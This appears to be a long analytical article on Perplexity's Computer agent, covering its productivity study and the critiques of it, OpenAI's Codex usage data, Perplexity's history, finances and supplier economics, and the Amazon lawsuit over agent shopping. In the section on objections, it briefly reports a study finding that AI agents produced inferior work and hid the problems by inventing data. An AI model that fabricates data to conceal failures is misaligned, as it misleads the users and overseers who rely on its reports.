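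At least one occupational task that never appeared in the Search sample was involved in 23% of Computer requests. Many tasks would be missing from that sample by chance, because it contained only 5,000 requests and the full list has 18,796 tasks. The paper does not give the share of Search requests with a task missing from the Computer sample, which would show how much chance matters.

People also find it harder to catch errors when they work outside their field. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject, although the difference between intermediate and expert users was modest.

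### The objections and the authors' answers

PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, published the most detailed criticism. It praised the matching but objected that Perplexity supplied the data and three of the four authors, and that the study tested no rival product. Perplexity's involvement has since grown closer. *Jeremy Yang* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement of a talk on 30 July, lists Yang as a member of Perplexity's technical staff and a former assistant professor at Harvard. The numbers may still be right, but nobody outside the company can check them without its records.

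In a newsletter article also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang defends Search as a demanding baseline because its users already have help from AI. A comparison with people who use no AI would show a larger gain. That is a fair answer to the objection that Search is too easy to beat, but a comparison with Search does not help a customer choose between Computer and Claude Cowork, which Yang places in the same category of general agents.

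The users were also unusual. According to the paper, the first three months attracted many power users and paying subscribers, who may write better requests than most people. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences between users within the sample but does not make the sample typical. Yang argues that the gains are probably larger on the complex jobs that had no match in Search. That may be true when the agent completes those jobs, but harder jobs also give it more chances to fail.

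The most serious gap is that no expert graded the output. The study relies on the dissatisfaction signal and on interviews in which users praised the quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* examined the work itself and found that agents produced inferior results and often hid the problems by inventing data. According to PPC Land, it compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks, and automation slowed people's work by 17.7% once the time spent checking results was included. Those agents were from 2025, and Computer's current models are much stronger, but the finding still shows why polished output and a lack of complaints are not enough to establish quality.

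Yang concedes that the time savings are only "approximate orders of magnitude". Timing people as they do the work would make the estimates more precise. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of agents on office work, 20 recruits did the tasks without a language model. At least two people did each task, and the researchers averaged the two shortest valid times. Having two people do each of 100 of the matched requests would take about 900 hours if the 269-minute average is right, and would cost roughly $41,000 in wages at $46 an hour.

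### OpenAI's study of Codex

In the same month, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use OpenAI's agent Codex. This is also a company study, since OpenAI supplied the data and two of the university researchers took part as paid contractors. But it makes no claim about how much time Codex saves.

A study of Codex use looked at the size of the jobs people delegate. A language model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Nobody timed the work, which is also a weakness of the estimates in the Perplexity study. The researchers checked the model against 1,000 competitive programming problems, but these are short puzzles and differ greatly from a day of office work.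 The percentages also count requests, whether or not Codex completed them.

In the Codex study, users were more than twice as likely to request over an hour's work in the first message of a conversation as in the fourth. If Computer's users behave similarly, matching sessions by their first message, as the Perplexity study did, accounts for the largest part of the job.

The figures on parallel work are less favourable to Perplexity's cost estimate, which leaves out wages for the time the agent is running. In the week before 11 June, about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two jobs at once. They may have done other work while they waited, but neither study shows how much of the waiting time people used.

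Growth is harder to compare because the Codex figure counts weekly users and the Computer figure counts cumulative requests. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June. Yang and colleagues report that cumulative Computer requests reached 84 times their first-week total after 90 days. Without any growth, they would have reached about 13 times that total, so the average week had about 6.5 times as many requests as the first, when only Max subscribers had access.

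### The claim of $1.6 million in four weeks

Perplexity had made a bolder claim in March, when it introduced Computer for businesses. PYMNTS's *Perplexity’s Computer for Enterprise Completed 3.25 Years of Work in Four Weeks* reports the company's estimate, based on more than 16,000 requests in internal testing, that Computer had saved about $1.6 million in labour costs. Perplexity said it had measured the work against benchmarks used by organisations such as McKinsey and Harvard, but the article does not give the calculation.

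A commenter on Hacker News worked out that the claim implied about $250 an hour. With 2,080 working hours in a year, 3.25 years are 6,760 hours, which gives $237 an hour. Each request comes to 25 minutes and $100. The time per request is modest, about half of what the later study implies, but the hourly rate seems too high. At $58 an hour, the wage that Yang and colleagues used for software work, the same hours would be worth about $390,000. Benefits and office costs would add to the wage but would be unlikely to quadruple it. Perplexity may have used the rates that consulting firms charge their clients, which would be a fair measure only if it would otherwise have hired consultants.

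## From answer engine to a business built on other companies' models

Perplexity launched Computer a little over three years after its first product and built much of it from parts it already had, such as a browser and a search engine. It still depends on models from other companies, and some of those companies now sell rival agents.

### The steps before Computer

Aravind Srinivas, Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski founded Perplexity in 2022. According to *Perplexity*, a company profile for investors (Hill and Segal, 2025), the company's first product used an OpenAI model to turn ordinary questions into database queries about Twitter posts. The product, Bird SQL, appeared in December 2022. About two months later, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data, and the founders turned to general search.

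Perplexity's search product searched the web, and then a language model wrote a short answer from the results. Chatbots of the time often invented facts, so Perplexity footnoted every factual sentence with its source. Kahn (2023), in *A.I.-powered chatbot Perplexity, backed by big names from Google and Meta*, reported 10 million visits in February 2023. Perplexity owned neither of the main parts, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and Microsoft's Bing supplied the search results. Computer still searches first and cites sources when it writes research reports.

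Perplexity then reduced its dependence on OpenAI. It adapted open-weight models from Mistral and Meta, which was cheaper and faster than training its own from scratch, and in February 2025 it released Sonar, based on Meta's Llama 3.3. It also let Pro subscribers choose their model. By October 2025 they could pick from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which were Computer's main suppliers at launch. Subscribers' choices gave Perplexity the kind of usage data that its executives later cited in favour of mixing models.

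Meanwhile, the company was moving from answering questions to producing finished work. In December 2024 it bought Carbon, a start-up that linked AI systems to outside data, and soon offered connectors for services such as Notion and Slack. It launched Deep Research, now part of Computer, in February 2025 and Labs in May. Labs, the closest predecessor to Computer, worked for ten minutes or more, ran code, and produced spreadsheets, dashboards and simple web apps.

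Perplexity released the Comet browser in July 2025, and Computer's browser agent builds on its technology. Srinivas also wanted the data a browser can collect, such as purchases and the time people spend on a page. A browser also gives a company a direct route to users, and in August Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Google's Chrome. That was almost twice Perplexity's value, which Fortune put at $18 billion that summer.

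Perplexity took longer to bring search in-house. In October 2025, Hill and Segal still described the company as dependent on an index of web pages from Brave, another search company. At the February 2026 briefing, executives said its search infrastructure was now fully independent, according to VentureBeat. By then Perplexity had been selling its search engine to developers for about four months, and executives said four of the seven largest technology companies used it in their products. They argued that Perplexity, unlike a company that sells only search, can see which passages a model uses in its final answer and improve the ranking accordingly. Owning the engine also let Perplexity give Computer's search programs access to the engine's individual functions.

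### Why answers were no longer enough

By mid-2025, every large AI company offered search with citations. Asplund wrote in *Perplexity at $148M/year* that this had turned Perplexity's original advantage into a commodity. Sacra, the research firm that published the article, later listed search, shopping, advertising and the browser among the areas Perplexity entered early. Its lead typically disappeared within 6 to 12 months as larger companies followed.

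Advertising did not solve the problem. Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024, stopped signing new advertisers in October 2025 and gave up on ads in February 2026. Executives said ads would make users doubt the answers. Sacra attributes the decision to Perplexity's smaller audience, about 100 million monthly users compared with about 1 billion for ChatGPT and 4 billion for Google. Audience size was probably the more important reason, since the company's chief business officer had said in 2024 that advertising was always part of the plan, and marketers complained about how few users they could reach.

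Without ads, users who don't pay only cost Perplexity money. In 2024, the company spent at least $57 million on models and infrastructure, including $33 million on free and trial users, according to internal documents cited by Hill and Segal. Heavy users on the $20 plan could be expensive too. Between late 2025 and early 2026, Perplexity cut some subscribers' Deep Research limit from roughly 500 queries a day to as few as 20 a month. Sacra writes that the tighter limits pushed heavy users towards the $200 plan.

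Computer suited a company in this position. Ordinary searches bring in no extra money once someone has subscribed, but an agent that uses credits can bring in more from the people who use it most.

### Revenue, users and valuation

Perplexity's revenue has grown much faster since the launch. Sacra's *Perplexity*, a regularly updated company page, estimates $232 million in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and $1 billion in November 2026. Srinivas gave the same $1 billion figure in mid-November, according to *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a wire item on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网.

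| | Around the launch | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $232 million (end of 2025) | $1 billion (November 2026) |
| Monthly users of all products | About 100 million | More than 100 million |
| Valuation | $20 billion | $20 billion, with talks in August at more than $30 billion |

Annualised revenue is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so a figure of $1 billion means about $83 million a month. Perplexity's total revenue for 2026 will be well below $1 billion. The annualised figure is still far above the $656 million that Perplexity projected by the end of 2026 in an earlier pitch to investors, according to The Information.

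The timing suggests that Computer caused much of this growth. Sacra estimates that monthly growth had slowed to less than 10% in the second half of 2025, and that revenue then jumped 50% in March. Some of that jump may have come from people who upgraded to Max because no cheaper plan included Computer at first. The user figures are less informative about Computer because they include people who only search.

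The higher valuation is not final. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Perplexity at over $30 billion valuation* (2026) described the negotiations in August, and there appears to be no public report that the deal has closed. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), Nvidia had first considered paying billions of dollars to license some of Perplexity's technology and hire some of its staff. Nvidia has its own reason to invest, since agents use a lot of computing and Perplexity could spend the money on Nvidia's chips.

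### Who keeps the money

When a customer pays for a task in Computer, Perplexity passes part of the money to the companies whose models did the work. If Srinivas is right that the product is the orchestration, with models as tools, customers will stay with whoever manages the work best, and model makers will have to compete for Perplexity's business. VentureBeat compares this to early cloud computing, when companies that built good software on rented infrastructure often earned more than the infrastructure's owners.

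Critics think the model makers have a stronger position than Perplexity. VentureBeat warns that they could restrict Perplexity's access to their models or give it worse service. 虎嗅网 says Perplexity's suppliers, which are also its rivals, put pressure on its costs.

A model maker can reduce Perplexity's profit while still selling it access to models. In a hypothetical example, a model maker spends $1 on computing for a task and charges Perplexity $2.50 for it. Either company spends another $0.50 per task on everything else. If customers pay $4 per task, Perplexity keeps $1, while the model maker would keep $2.50 by selling the same task through its own agent. If the model maker then lowers its agent's price to $3 and Perplexity has to match it, Perplexity keeps nothing and the model maker still keeps $1.50.

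Routing is Perplexity's main defence. The amount it keeps per task is

P − o − (1 − s) × w − s × u,

where P is the customer's price, o is the other costs, w is the supplier's price for the model work, u is the cost of a cheaper model, and s is the share of tasks that the cheaper model can do. If Perplexity can run an open-weight model for $0.50 and send half the tasks to it, it keeps $1 per task even at the lower price of $3. Being able to switch is therefore valuable to Perplexity even where mixing models does not improve the results.

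The two sides expect different things to happen to prices, access and margins.

| | If orchestration is the product | If the model makers have the power | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Competition makes models cheaper for Perplexity | Suppliers undercut Perplexity with their own agents | Signs of both |
| Access | Suppliers keep selling to a good customer | Suppliers restrict their best models | New models kept arriving, at least one with conditions |
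| Margins | Perplexity keeps more as it grows | Most of the growth goes to suppliers | No detailed figures |

Perplexity has gained from price competition between its suppliers, as with the cheaper Grok 4.6. But OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their own agents by subscription, and SemiAnalysis estimates that those plans can include far more computing than subscribers pay for. Perplexity pays them for every token, so it would lose money on an equally generous plan.

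At launch, Srinivas told Goldman that he was not worried about suppliers limiting Perplexity's access to their models. He said Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations, and that Perplexity would adapt if anything changed. So far he has mostly been right, since Computer was still using new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. The closest thing to a restriction in Perplexity's announcements is the account conditions for GPT-6 Astra, which either OpenAI or Perplexity may have set.

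But nine months is a short test. Perplexity reportedly paid OpenAI only $15 million to $20 million for models in 2024. It is now probably both a much larger customer and a larger competitor, so suppliers have reasons both to keep it and to cut it off. In May, Perplexity switched its default orchestrator from Claude to GPT-5.5, which shows that it could survive losing one supplier. If it lost both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would have to rely on Google, xAI and open-weight models. Bird SQL had no alternative when Twitter closed off its data.

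The evidence on Perplexity's margins is poor. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Perplexity reported 60% for 2024, but it had counted the $57 million or more it spent on models and infrastructure as research and development. Hill and Segal write that its gross profit would have been negative if that spending had been counted as a direct cost. At the 2026 briefing, Srinivas spoke of healthy margins but gave no breakdown.

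In April he wrote that revenue had grown from $100 million to $500 million with only 34% more staff, according to Business Today (2026). That implies revenue per employee rose about 3.7-fold, but the dispute is over the cost of models, not salaries. Yang and colleagues put model costs at $4 to $10 per task in their usage study. At $4 per task, 50 tasks would use up a Max subscriber's entire $200 monthly fee.

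A stock market listing would help settle the question, because Perplexity would have to publish audited accounts. In June, Srinivas was planning a listing for 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026). By November, he thought 2027 was possible, according to Dobler's *Srinivas* (2026).

### Rivals since the launch

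Besides OpenClaw and Claude Cowork, Computer now competes with OpenAI's Dots and Meta's agent, Muse. If Sacra's range of 6 to 12 months applies to Computer, any lead it had should be gone by February 2027.

Perplexity's annualised revenue doubled between April and November despite the competition. One reason may be that most people had not yet chosen an agent. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*, from June, reports that fewer than 1% of active consumers on most of OpenAI's plans had used its agent Codex in the previous 28 days. Among active users at organisations outside OpenAI, the share was about 17%, up from almost none in August 2025. That leaves room for Perplexity, but it would have to win most of these people away from a product they already use, and OpenAI could still move many of them to its own agents.

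### Amazon and the claim that an agent acts as the user

An agent also depends on websites that allow it access. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over Comet's assistant, which can shop on Amazon for a user. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) describes the main complaint, that Comet did not disclose when an agent was shopping. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short line of text. If Comet had identified its assistant in that line, Amazon could have blocked the assistant.

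Perplexity's executives answered that an agent is an extension of its user. They compared it to a personal shopper and said customers should be able to employ one instead of having to use Amazon's own assistant, Rufus.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026 a district judge in California found that Amazon would probably succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. An appeals court soon put the ban on hold.

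On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it. The main issue in the court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), was who accesses Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests Amazon's pages from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They added that under Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary users could be prosecuted for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

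Earlier cases were of limited help to the judges. In one, the company Power Ventures was liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In another, a lower court declined to hold the maker of a browser extension liable under the same law when the extension passively copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users. Comet's assistant does more than copy data, but Perplexity does not contact Amazon's servers itself.

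The decision is narrower than Perplexity's slogan about personal shoppers suggests. Judge Smith wrote that it covers only this law, a similar California law and the facts in the record. Amazon can still set rules for its customers through its terms of service, and the court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law. If the user is the one who enters the site, Amazon might also enforce its terms against the user, such as by closing their account.

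Computer's cloud version differs because its browser does not run on the user's machine, so requests for pages come from Perplexity's side. The judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity might gain access to Amazon's servers on other facts. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) likewise limits the ruling's protection to agents on a shopper's own machine. A user who sends Computer's cloud browser to Amazon therefore can't assume the same protection applies. Personal Computer, when it works through a browser on the user's Mac, is closer to the situation the court considered.

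Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and no later ruling appears to be public. The appeals court sent the case back to the district court, so it is not over.

### Publishers and Computer's sources

The New York Times, Dow Jones (which publishes The Wall Street Journal) and several other publishers have sued Perplexity for copyright infringement. If they win, Perplexity may have to pay for more of the articles that Computer uses or do without them. It already shares revenue with some publishers, including Time and the Los Angeles Times.

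Perplexity executives told reporters that a link to The New York Times does not necessarily mean that the company's software has read the article there. It may have found a summary elsewhere and cited the original so that the newspaper gets the visit. However, the summary may contain a mistake that is not in the article.
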